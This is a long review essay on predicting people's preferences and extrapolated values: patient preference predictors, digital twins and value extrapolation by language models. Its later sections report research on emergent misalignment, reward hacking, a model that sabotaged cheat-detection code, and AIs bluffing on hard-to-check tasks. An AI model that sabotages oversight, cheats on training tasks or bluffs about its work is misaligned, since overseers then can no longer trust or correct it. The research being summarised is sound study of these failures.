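A viewer can say when a film recommender is wrong, but Earp and colleagues (2026) list reasons why a prediction of an incapacitated patient's choice can rarely be checked this way. There may be no record of her wishes, and she can't be asked while she is incapacitated. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never be asked. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before.

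*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes a project that faces this difficulty. A researcher named Ahmad is preparing to test models on data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital, including the severity of patients' injuries, their medical history and their earlier treatment choices. He can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and later says it was right. The eventual goal is for the models to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are.

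Checking predictions only with survivors also biases the test. If a model predicts that a patient would refuse life support and the doctors act on this, the patient will usually die, and nobody will find out whether the prediction was wrong. The cases that can be checked will mostly be those in which doctors gave treatment. Some of these patients will be glad to be alive even though they would have refused beforehand, so a model that always recommended treatment could look more accurate than it was.

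Researchers therefore usually test predictors on people who can still decide, using hypothetical scenarios. Earp and colleagues also suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, by predicting their answers from older data and then asking them. Both methods provide a definite answer to check the prediction against, but the person's answer may later change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time.

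This instability limits how accurate any predictor can be, as does disagreement among a person's legitimate extrapolations. Suppose people repeat their earlier yes-or-no answers 70% of the time. If they waver equally on every question, a predictor that always knew their settled inclination would match a single answer about 82% of the time. If they are firm on some questions and completely undecided on the rest, it would match only 70%. A score of 70.6% might then be close to the best possible, and a score of 95% would suggest that the questions were unusually easy.

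Some changes are real changes of mind. These matter because substituted judgement usually refers to the values a person held when she was last able to decide, so what she wrote ten years ago counts only as far as she still agreed with it at that point. A predictor trained on old data could accurately reproduce values she no longer held when she lost the ability to decide. Developers could measure how quickly predictions go out of date by asking the same people again after a month, a year and five years, and checking the original model's accuracy each time.

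### Which answer the predictor should aim for

So far, a correct prediction has meant one that matches what the patient said or would have said. Developers of a tool for resuscitation decisions write in a BMJ blog post that they first had to choose whether to predict the decision already in the patient's records, the one the patient would have wanted, the one patient and doctor would have reached together, or the one that would be best for the patient. Medical records supply plenty of data on the recorded decision, but it is the furthest of the four from substituted judgement, because doctors and hospital routines help determine what the records contain.

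Earp and colleagues (2026) want the P4 to predict a patient's considered preferences, which can differ from the choices the patient would actually make. They give the example of someone who has always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. If this patient is unconscious and needs intravenous medicine, Earp and colleagues think the doctors should give it, because the fear never represented the patient's deeper values. But the experiments score predictors against what people say or choose, so a predictor could do well in all of them and still predict refusals that come from fear.

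Mistaken beliefs cause the same problem. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed older adults in Switzerland and found that people who overestimated the chance of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. Suppose a man would want CPR only if it gave him at least a 30% chance of survival. He believes the chance is 50%, so he tells a survey that he wants it. For patients whose hearts stop in hospital, the real figure is below 20%. A model that predicts "yes" is scored as correct, although he would say "no" if he knew the odds.

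The survey shows an association, and some people may be optimistic about CPR because they already want it. Even so, the remedy is simple. Researchers could tell people the survival rates before asking for their choice, or record what they believe along with what they want. A predictor could then target the informed answer, and its makers could measure how often that differs from the uninformed one.

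Fears and values are harder to separate than facts and errors. Few people would defend a phobia of needles as part of who they are, but a woman might refuse a ventilator because she dreads depending on other people. A developer might classify this as an irrational fear, while she might say independence is what she cares about most. If the AI is trained to predict something other than what she would actually have said, somebody has to decide which of her reasons count while she is unable to object.

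Some critics doubt that any prediction, however accurate, can replace a decision. In another BMJ blog post, the philosopher Marco Annoni argues that respecting someone's autonomy involves more than giving them the right treatment. Funer and Hempeler similarly argue that an advance directive is not only evidence of what a person wants but also an act by which she settles the matter, much as signing a contract does more than show an intention to pay. A P4 can supply only the evidence. On this view, a valid directive should override even a perfectly accurate prediction, and hospitals should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written.

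Decades of campaigns have persuaded only a minority of people to write an advance directive, so there will still be many patients like S. Other ethicists have suggested that a P4 could draft a directive for a person to correct and approve while she is well, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. Her corrections would show where the model was wrong while it could still be fixed. If she read the draft before signing it, her approval would make it her own decision rather than a prediction.

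## Digital twins of named individuals

A patient preference predictor answers one kind of question for someone who can't answer it. Researchers and companies also build general-purpose versions called digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person to answer as that person would. Market researchers want twins to stand in for survey respondents, and some developers want them to negotiate, vote or attend meetings. Most people with a digital twin can still speak for themselves, so the twin's answers are much easier to check than a prediction about an unconscious patient.

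### How researchers build and score a twin

Building a digital twin often requires no further training of the model. Researchers put an interview transcript or a long list of a person's survey answers into the prompt, add a new question, and tell the model to answer as that person would. In the best-known early study, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, an AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for two hours each, which produced about 6,500 words per person. The resulting twins predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

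The 85% is measured against how well participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains. If someone repeats 80% of her answers and her twin matches 68% of them, the twin scores 85%. This is a reasonable allowance for unstable answers, but the score alone doesn't show how much the interview contributed, since twins given only demographic facts, such as age and region, scored about 70%. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a later version of the study, in which twins scored 83% with the interview and 74% with demographics alone.

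### What 500 answers add

Well-known survey questions and experiments may be in a model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore ran 19 new studies on topics from online privacy to luxury goods, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. They recruited people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background for a public dataset. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers, then ran the same new studies on it.

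The researchers scored accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. For each question, they also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers across participants, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The table also shows what each accuracy would mean on a seven-point scale.

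| Data the model received | Accuracy | Average error on a 1–7 scale | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 1.51 points | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 1.52 points | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 1.60 points | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 2.23 points | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model predicting how people respond in general. Giving it everything the researchers had learned about a person reduced the average error by less than a tenth of a point, and the difference between using 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

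The correlations show a clearer benefit from personal data, but they are low. If answers were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.197 would mean that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, where a coin toss would manage 50%. (The correlation without personal data isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

### How a twin can score well with little information about its original

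Suppose four people rate a proposal from 1 to 7. One set of digital twins gives the same typical rating for all four. Another set ranks the people correctly but overstates each rating by a point.

| | Person's answer | Typical-answer twin | Overstating twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Dev | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.83** | **0.83** |
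| **Correlation** | | **0** | **1** |

Both sets of twins are wrong by one point on average, so they are equally accurate, but the typical-answer twins don't distinguish Ann from Dev. The overstating twins would be far more useful to a company looking for likely supporters, which could correct them by subtracting a point. The typical-answer twins misrepresent people with unusual views, as does a treatment predictor that always gives the most common answer.

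Some researchers instead calculate the correlation across all the questions one person answered. This makes a twin look more accurate because people largely agree about which statements deserve high ratings. Suppose the average ratings for "I would help a lost child", "I enjoy commuting" and "I would steal from a friend" are 7, 3 and 1. Ann answers 6, 4 and 1, and Ben answers 7, 2 and 1. A twin that repeated the averages would have a correlation of 0.95 with Ann and 0.98 with Ben, although it would give identical answers for both and miss their largest disagreement, about commuting.

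Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found this pattern with six models. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, while correlations across questions for the same twins were medium to large. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's much higher correlations were also across questions.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than those of the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from those of the people they represented by an average of 0.252, but from those of the same model with no personal data by only 0.175, and from those of twins built from demographics alone by 0.132. The researchers call these distortions insufficient individuation and stereotyping.

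The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Some of their errors were systematic. They trusted other people more than their originals did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants. They also gave ideas lower creativity ratings when the ideas were labelled as coming from humans. If a person delegated her opinions to such a twin, some of the opinions given in her name would be the model's.

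The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins knew facts that their originals didn't and more often chose the answer that a textbook would recommend. Zhang and Ma found that twins running on one model put the number of countries in Africa at 54 in 99.95% of cases, whereas people's estimates shift towards whatever number they have just seen. In a vaccination dilemma, about 45% of people typically refuse, but refusal rates for five of the six models were between 0.2% and 9.4%. Each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 biases that the researchers looked for.

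A digital twin that shows a human bias may be repeating its training data. In the mega-study, default options strongly influenced the twins in a famous experiment but not in a new one that tested the same tendency.

### Whether a more rational twin is a better one

A hyper-rational twin is a worse copy of a person, but extrapolated values are also supposed to be free of that person's mistakes. In Yudkowsky's formula, extrapolation keeps what someone values and replaces their beliefs with more accurate ones. A twin that gives the correct number of African countries, where the person would get it wrong, has made this kind of replacement.

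Some errors of reasoning are equally easy to disown. Suppose a die has four green sides and two red ones, and someone wins a pound for each correct guess. Many people guess green about two-thirds of the time, which wins on 56% of rolls, but always guessing green wins on 67%. Anyone who only wants the money would presumably accept the correction, so a twin that always guesses green fits their considered preference better than their own guesses do.

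The vaccination dilemma is harder. Suppose a disease will kill 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine that prevents it will kill 5. A mother who refuses the vaccine because she misread the figures would probably change her mind if she understood them. But another mother may understand them perfectly and feel that a death she causes is three times as bad as one she fails to prevent. She counts the vaccine's 5 deaths as 15, which is more than the disease's 10, so refusing follows from her values. Philosophers disagree about whether that weighting is defensible. A twin that almost always accepts the vaccine would fix the first mother's mistake but override the second mother's values, and you can't tell from its answer alone which it has done.

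Hyper-rationality and ideological bias also occur together. A twin can have better beliefs than the person it copies while taking some of its opinions from the model. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving people the relevant facts and arguments, waiting a few days and asking them again. If people moved towards their twins' earlier answers on factual questions but not on questions of trust or taxation, hyper-rationality would help twins predict people's considered answers and ideological bias would not. Researchers should also check whether each person's twin predicted the new answers better than the model did without personal data. If it didn't, the personal data would have added nothing to the prediction.

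Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as "well-informed advisors" than as copies. This seems sensible because the second mother can reject advice, while a stand-in would already have decided for her.

### Other data and newer models

The choice of model doesn't fully explain the low correlations in the mega-study. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, and the best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. They also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to each new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people in the training data. The 500 answers may contain little information about how someone will respond to a new question.

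Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results with the German Socio-Economic Panel, which asks households about topics such as work, family and spending. They built twins of 500 participants and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%, from Gemma 4, and the best correlation was 0.590, from Qwen 3. On the same assumption as before, a twin with that correlation would put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. The questions probably explain much of the improvement. Someone's job, income and family reveal a good deal about their other answers in a household survey, but not about their reaction to a new experiment. The result is therefore encouraging for the use of twins on familiar matters, but is weaker evidence that they can deal with new ones.

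Other work in 2026 also suggests that the relevance of the data matters. Zhang and Ma found that twins given only the data most relevant to personality predicted answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well as twins given all the data. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts instead, and the posts didn't consistently improve predictions. For people with very high or very low scores on a trait, the predictions often stayed near the middle. A low average error can hide this problem because most people score near the middle. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

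Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, reorganised each person's survey answers into sections on their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate things. This raised accuracy slightly, by about 1.2 percentage points on two small GPT-5.4 models.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) explains why good results for a group can reveal so little about its members. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged, but the answers would no longer represent the individuals they were assigned to. In the paper's tests, twins often reproduced average effects while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer data improved some measures but didn't reliably fix this.

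### Twins that act for people

A twin's wrong survey answer does little harm to the person it models, but a twin that acts on that person's behalf can commit them to something. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical designer, Maya, whose twin answers her emails and attends minor meetings. It agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have made bluntly. Her managers and clients like the quick replies, so the people best placed to notice the twin's mistakes have little reason to complain.

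*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal standard for group decisions, under which a digital representative should simulate a person's behaviour so that the decision procedure produces an equivalent outcome. The researchers fine-tuned language models to represent people in a process for finding consensus and concluded that the approach is feasible.

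Judging a digital twin by whether the group reaches the same decision can hide the twin's errors. If a committee would vote 7–2 for a motion and a twin replacing one of the seven votes the wrong way, the motion still passes 6–3. If the committee would vote 5–4, the same error by a twin of one of the five reverses the decision. The twin therefore has to match outcomes across many groups and questions before the test shows much about the person it represents. The test also compares the twin with what she would have done, including any mistakes. Because discussion can change people's minds, a faithful twin would have to predict which arguments would persuade her as well as her initial views.

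*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where this kind of delegation already happens. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join debates without consulting the user, write an opinion in their name, and rank proposed statements of the group's position. A voting rule picks the winning statement. By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

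Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 from notes and 0.649 after an interview, on a measure where 1 means two texts are practically the same. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views. Similarity is also only an indirect sign of error, since users might agree with each other. Still, the pattern fits the mega-study, where twins gave answers close to the model's own.

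Users can correct anything an agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the lack of corrections is poor evidence that they approved. A correction changes only what the agent writes in future, and its earlier opinions on similar topics stay the same.

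### Whether people recognise their own values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a friendly bot for about a month. A model then used the conversations to predict their answers to a 57-question survey of values. On a six-point scale, 30.1% of its predictions were exactly right and 63.6% were within one point. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because always predicting 4 would be within one point of any answer of 3, 4 or 5.

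In a blind comparison, 75% of participants thought a chart of their survey answers represented them better than one based on their chats. Even so, 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

The model's explanations seem to have influenced the participants. One man had rated the importance of his country's security to him as 5 out of 6. The model predicted 2 and gave as its explanation that he had never mentioned it. After reading this, he said the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. But people rarely discuss national security with a chatbot, so his not mentioning it doesn't show that he didn't care about it. Another participant realised from an explanation that she had misread some of the survey questions, so the model's answers were better than hers.

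Both people moved towards the model's answer, so a researcher who counted agreements would record two successes. To tell whether the model had corrected each person or merely persuaded them, the researcher would need to know what they thought after checking the reasoning, preferably some time later and after reading an equally fluent argument for the opposite answer.

### Gwern's case for personal models

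In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that current chatbots make poor twins because companies train them to have one agreeable personality for everybody, and because they don't retain corrections for long. Gwern, who has founded a company to develop an alternative, proposes a model that keeps training on one user's writing, messages and answers. It would emulate the user's values and do far more work than the user could. It would ask the user questions whenever it was unsure, often at first and later only a few hard ones a day.

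On Gwern's view, nobody needs to solve value extrapolation. If the user's values change or a case is unclear, the model queries the user and learns from the reply. Its values need only stay close to the user's for one lifetime. Gwern also thinks that the main differences between people amount to perhaps a few thousand bits, so well-chosen questions could reveal them quickly.

This is a better plan than copying someone from old data, because it collects missing information when a decision requires it. It depends on the model recognising when it is unsure. Gwern suggests running several versions of the model and asking the user when they disagree, but versions that share a bias will agree on the same wrong answer. On Habermolt, the agents that users ran themselves presumably used a wider range of models than the site's own agents, but their opinions were just as alike. Continued training on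 one person might reduce this shared bias, but Gwern's prototype was still exploratory in summer 2026.

Asking the user questions also depends on the quality of the answers. A reply given in two seconds reflects a momentary preference, however well the model chose the question. Gwern sets a more demanding test of success, which is that the user should be able to say of the output, "that is what I would have said—but better". Judging what is better takes reflection, so the proposal still relies on extrapolation, but the user approves each result. Gwern envisages spending up to 160 minutes on each essay the model writes, which is enough time for such a judgement. But Gwern also wants people to delegate political participation to these models on far more issues than they have time to follow, and the user would then see only the questions the model was unsure about.

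## A language model asked to reflect on a person's behalf

With Gwern's personal model, the user still has to do the reflecting and judge each result. Someone who has no time to reflect, or is unable to, would need the model to reflect for them. The model could try to work out what that person would want after long reflection. Or it could extrapolate its own values and act on those, if they would turn out about as good as a person's.

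Both ideas rely on a language model. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text (pre-training), then reward it for answering users as a helpful assistant would (post-training). Neither objective refers to anyone's extrapolated values, so any ability to extrapolate them would have to be a by-product.

### Asking for the conclusion in a prompt

In a 2024 proposal, the user tells the model to do what they would have wanted it to do if they had considered the matter carefully for a while. This is Yudkowsky's extrapolation for a single person, without the four steps. The proposer saw the simplicity as an advantage, since the whole implementation is a prompt and the system does no further optimisation after training.

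Critics replied that a model trained only to predict text will write whatever would probably follow the prompt on the internet. If a prompt asks for the blueprints of a working fusion power station, the most likely continuation is fiction or a mistake, because nobody has yet designed one. A more capable predictor would predict that continuation more accurately, so it would be no more likely to produce a real design. A request for a proof that there are infinitely many primes works well because the internet contains plenty of correct ones. But no text records what anybody wanted after a thousand years of careful thought, so a good predictor would presumably write what an author today would imagine such a person saying.

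One defence was that a model absorbs the knowledge of millions of authors, and we can charitably describe it as using that knowledge to pursue a goal, much as we say that people have goals although they are made of molecules. The objection already grants that the model has the knowledge, so this doesn't answer it. A perfect simulation of the molecules in a person picking an apple would show somebody picking an apple, but a perfect prediction of internet text about fusion would not contain a working power station.

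A better defence is that assistants are no longer pure text predictors, because developers now also train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards correct solutions even if no one has written them down, so a model can learn to solve problems that its training text leaves unsolved. But a computer can't check an answer about Ruth's extrapolated values. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual and writing tasks, and that they often appear to be bluffing. Reflecting on someone's behalf is such a task, so a fluent answer is weak evidence that the model did anything resembling reflection.

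The instruction is also ambiguous, because what someone would conclude depends on how long they think and in what circumstances. A defender suggested that any of several conclusions might be good enough, since none of them is likely to involve killing everybody. Critics answered that a system with some other aim could pick whichever reading suited that aim. A system that optimises hard could also find a reading nobody intended. Under a related proposal, the AI would check its interpretation with the person before acting, which would help Ruth but not an unconscious patient.

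Asking a model for something more modest, such as what Ruth would think after a week, seems easier to defend. One participant in the discussion guessed that extrapolation is fairly stable at first, say for someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long with ten times as much information, even if it never settles on one final answer. Training text contains examples of ordinary reflection, such as diaries, published retractions and letters in which people explain why they changed their minds. A model can learn from these, but it still needs a good deal of information about Ruth.

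### Imitating the person and running the imitation for longer

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes copying the person who would do the reflecting, rather than predicting where the reflection would lead. It starts from a thought experiment in which a computer scans someone's brain and runs a copy of it at high speed. The copy begins with the original's values and has far more time to think, so near-perfect alignment between a weaker mind and a stronger one is possible in principle, at least for some people. Since nobody can yet scan a brain this way, a program would instead observe one person and learn to predict their actions, until running the program amounted to running the person.

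The imitation would reach the results of long reflection by a series of ordinary steps, so nobody would need to have written those results down. But this works only if the program learns how the person thinks. The digital twins in the previous section reproduce some of a person's answers, which is a much weaker achievement.

Yudkowsky gives a general reason to doubt that imitation would produce a copy. He compares the imitator to an alien actress, who has to be cleverer than the person she is predicting because prediction takes more work than behaving. One simulation of Ruth would give you one thing she might say next. But training usually scores an imitator by the probability it gave to what she actually said, and estimating that probability might take thousands of simulations. A successful imitator could therefore contain a powerful search process instead of a copy of Ruth. Such a process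 might predict her well in familiar situations and do something quite different in new ones.

The essay accepts the argument but proposes a way round it. If Ruth's next action followed with certainty from the information available, a single simulation would be enough to predict it, and the actress would have no advantage over a copy. The essay therefore suggests giving the program recordings of the person's brain activity. Very recent recordings would make the task too easy, because they would reveal a choice the person had just made. The program would therefore get older and older recordings as training went on. It would also be trained from scratch, because a program that began as a large language model might already be much cleverer than the person, which would make any failure more dangerous.

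The proposed program would be very different from the language models people use today. According to the essay, the main obstacle is that the program must learn to predict only the person, not the world around them, which would require a very carefully controlled environment. Pure imitation would also probably use computing power less efficiently than ordinary training, according to the essay, so companies would have a reason to prefer ordinary training.

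Even a good imitation of a person could drift away from that person as it runs. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance, at each step of its thinking, of doing something the person would not have done, the probability that it never does so is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. But a person who reflected twice would also take different steps each time, so the drift matters only if it is larger than the differences among the person's own possible reflections. Nobody can test this, because a person cannot be returned to the same starting state to reflect again.

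The copy may also have interests of its own. The essay's author wants to spend ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. A copy with the same wish would want to solve them itself. To act for the original, it would have to replace "I" with "the person I came from" throughout its values, which may not work for values closely tied to being one particular person. The author is confident a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, but thinks only some people's copies would act almost entirely on the original's behalf.

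### The dispute over Claude's extrapolated values

A more radical option is to use the model's own values. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) adapts a document that Evan Hubinger wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He considered most current language models "pretty well aligned", and his favourite was Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus. If he had to choose between Claude 3 Opus's coherent extrapolated volition and a median human's, he thought it would be a close call, but he would probably pick Claude's, depending on the details of the setup.

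Yudkowsky disagreed in a comment under the post, writing that Claude 3 Opus had covered "not more than one millionth" of the distance to having an extrapolated volition at least as good as a median human's. The figure is a judgement about overconfidence, not a measurement. Yudkowsky was alluding to a story about BACON, an early program that looked for numerical patterns in scientific data. When someone asked the AI pioneer Herbert Simon how many scientific lifetimes a five-hour run of BACON represented, he said probably not more than one. The writer Douglas Hofstadter remarked that he would have said one millionth.

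Yudkowsky's reason is Goodhart's curse, applied this time to the model's own preferences. A model that had come to like grateful conversations would help people while it could only answer questions, but with enough power it could get far more such conversations from machines built to produce them. He expects that, given unlimited options, none of Claude 3 Opus's actual preferences would lead to the same choice as the corresponding part of a human who came to want "complicated humane things". He allows that the model might have a preference matching that of a human whose extrapolated values ended in maximising pleasure.

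Hubinger replied that the answer depends on how the extrapolation works. He had imagined extrapolating one individual while increasing its intelligence, so he doubted that Claude's current lack of ability mattered much. He also expected Claude to defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what humans want, which was a large part of why he might choose it. Another commenter objected that a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would then do even better than Claude. Hubinger accepted that if such a rock has an extrapolated volition, it is to ask Evan.

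Yudkowsky similarly argued that deference requires little information. He thought that, given a sufficiently generous extrapolation procedure, one could match humanity's extrapolated volition by adding about 30 bits to Claude 3 Opus, roughly telling it to go and do what humanity would want. For GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, he put the figure at 31 bits. Thirty bits are enough to pick one option out of about a billion, which is very little information compared with the size of either model. The result of such a procedure therefore depends very little on the model's own values. Yudkowsky had meant a different procedure, one that starts from the model's own preferences.

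Much of the disagreement was therefore about what they were comparing. If Claude defers, Hubinger's preference for it is reasonable, but somebody still has to supply the method for extrapolating human values. If it doesn't, his claim needs evidence about what Claude's preferences would become, and the good behaviour of a model with limited options provides little.

Mitchell Porter, another commenter, suggested that the result depends on whether the extrapolation works from a mind's behaviour or from its underlying dispositions. A procedure based mainly on behaviour might give the same result for Claude and a human, because Claude's stated values and its reasoning about them are mostly quite human. One based on dispositions might find something in Claude that its behaviour had never revealed. The same applies to people, whose stated values also come from a poorly understood process. But we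 have more reason to trust the extrapolation of a stranger's values than of Claude's, because strangers have brains like ours and we have seen what unusually clever or kind people are like.

One commenter would be content with AIs whose ideals were compatible with human ones but not identical to them, and thought several different ideal agents might all be ethical. That standard is sensible for AIs that coexist with people, but too low for one that stands in for a person. Greenie might be happy to live alongside an ethical banker without wanting the banker to choose her career. A model could be kind to everyone and still have quite different ideas from theirs about how they should live.

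### How training on a narrow task changes a model more broadly

Hubinger separates the problem of overseeing a system cleverer than its overseers from the problem of ensuring that it behaves well for the right reasons. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports early evidence on the second problem from agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. The training reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same behaviour, just as "order what she eats" and "order foil bags" did for the pantry.

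Narrow training can change how a language model behaves well outside the training task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

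Cheating during training can have the same effect. In November 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks like those used in the company's real training. When they asked it to work on code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though it kept cheating.

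These changes can be reversed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 first on data known to cause emergent misalignment and then on data known to undo it. The models' descriptions of themselves shifted along with the training. This is encouraging for developers who want to repair a model, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to extrapolate its values. A few thousand examples can apparently change the starting point of the extrapolation, so whoever chooses them has a large influence on the result.

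In *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* (2025), Josh Snider asked 22 models from five companies how they would want to be modified. This bears on extrapolation because a mind that chooses its own improvements is taking the first step. All the models rejected clearly harmful changes, such as becoming deceptive or hostile, but they otherwise differed greatly. The correlation that Snider used to measure a preference for aligned traits was between 0.62 and 0.72 for Anthropic's models, but only 0.037 for Grok 4.1, which is not significantly different from zero. Snider concludes that developers have to aim for alignment and that models would not reach it by themselves. These are self-reports, and a model may have learned what to say about itself without acting accordingly. But if even the stated preferences depend this much on the developer, a user who relies on a model's own extrapolated values is relying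 to a large extent on the company that trained it.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model trained to write insecure code might talk of taking over the world. A language model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, or personas, because it has to predict text by and about many different people. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and each training example provides evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Somebody who slips security flaws into a customer's program is more likely to be malicious than somebody who doesn't, so training on such examples shifts the Assistant towards malice in general.

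In its strictest form, this idea treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would write the example.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially gives a 90% probability to a careful assistant, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. The careful assistant has a 1% chance of writing a given piece of insecure code, the careless one 20% and the malicious one 50%.

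| Insecure examples in training | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 16% |
| 2 | 1% | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

Suppose instead that the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. All three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues report that a model trained on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly request it. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

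After 6,000 examples, the calculation would leave practically no doubt about the character, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions after real fine-tuning on that many. A malicious character might sometimes hide its malice, which would explain part of the difference, but Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Research on the models' internal activity supports the general idea better. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that becomes stronger after such fine-tuning, and they could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting it. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

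The persona selection model helps clarify the dispute over Claude's extrapolated values. On one extreme view, the underlying network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. Extrapolating Claude's values would then mean extrapolating those of a human-like character, which is roughly what Hubinger seems to have had in mind. On the opposite view, the network is an alien agent that merely plays the Assistant, as Yudkowsky described Claude 3 Opus. The character's values would then reveal little about what the agent would do with more power. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth, and expect that much more post-training could allow the network to develop aims that belong to no character.

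Between these extremes, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If a company trained a model to keep users talking, the mechanism might learn to select whichever character each user found most engaging. None of the characters would need to want this. Someone who examined each character's values would find nothing wrong, but the system as a whole would be optimizing for engagement, as a social media feed does.

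An experiment in the same work suggests a further problem for prompted extrapolation. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, stopped before the result, and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the version with only pre-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle how much agency lies outside the Assistant, but here preferences acquired in post-training affected a prediction about an event that didn't depend on the Assistant's choices. If the same happens when a model predicts what Ruth would conclude, its prediction will lean towards conclusions that the Assistant prefers.

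### Whether a human-like character would mature like a human

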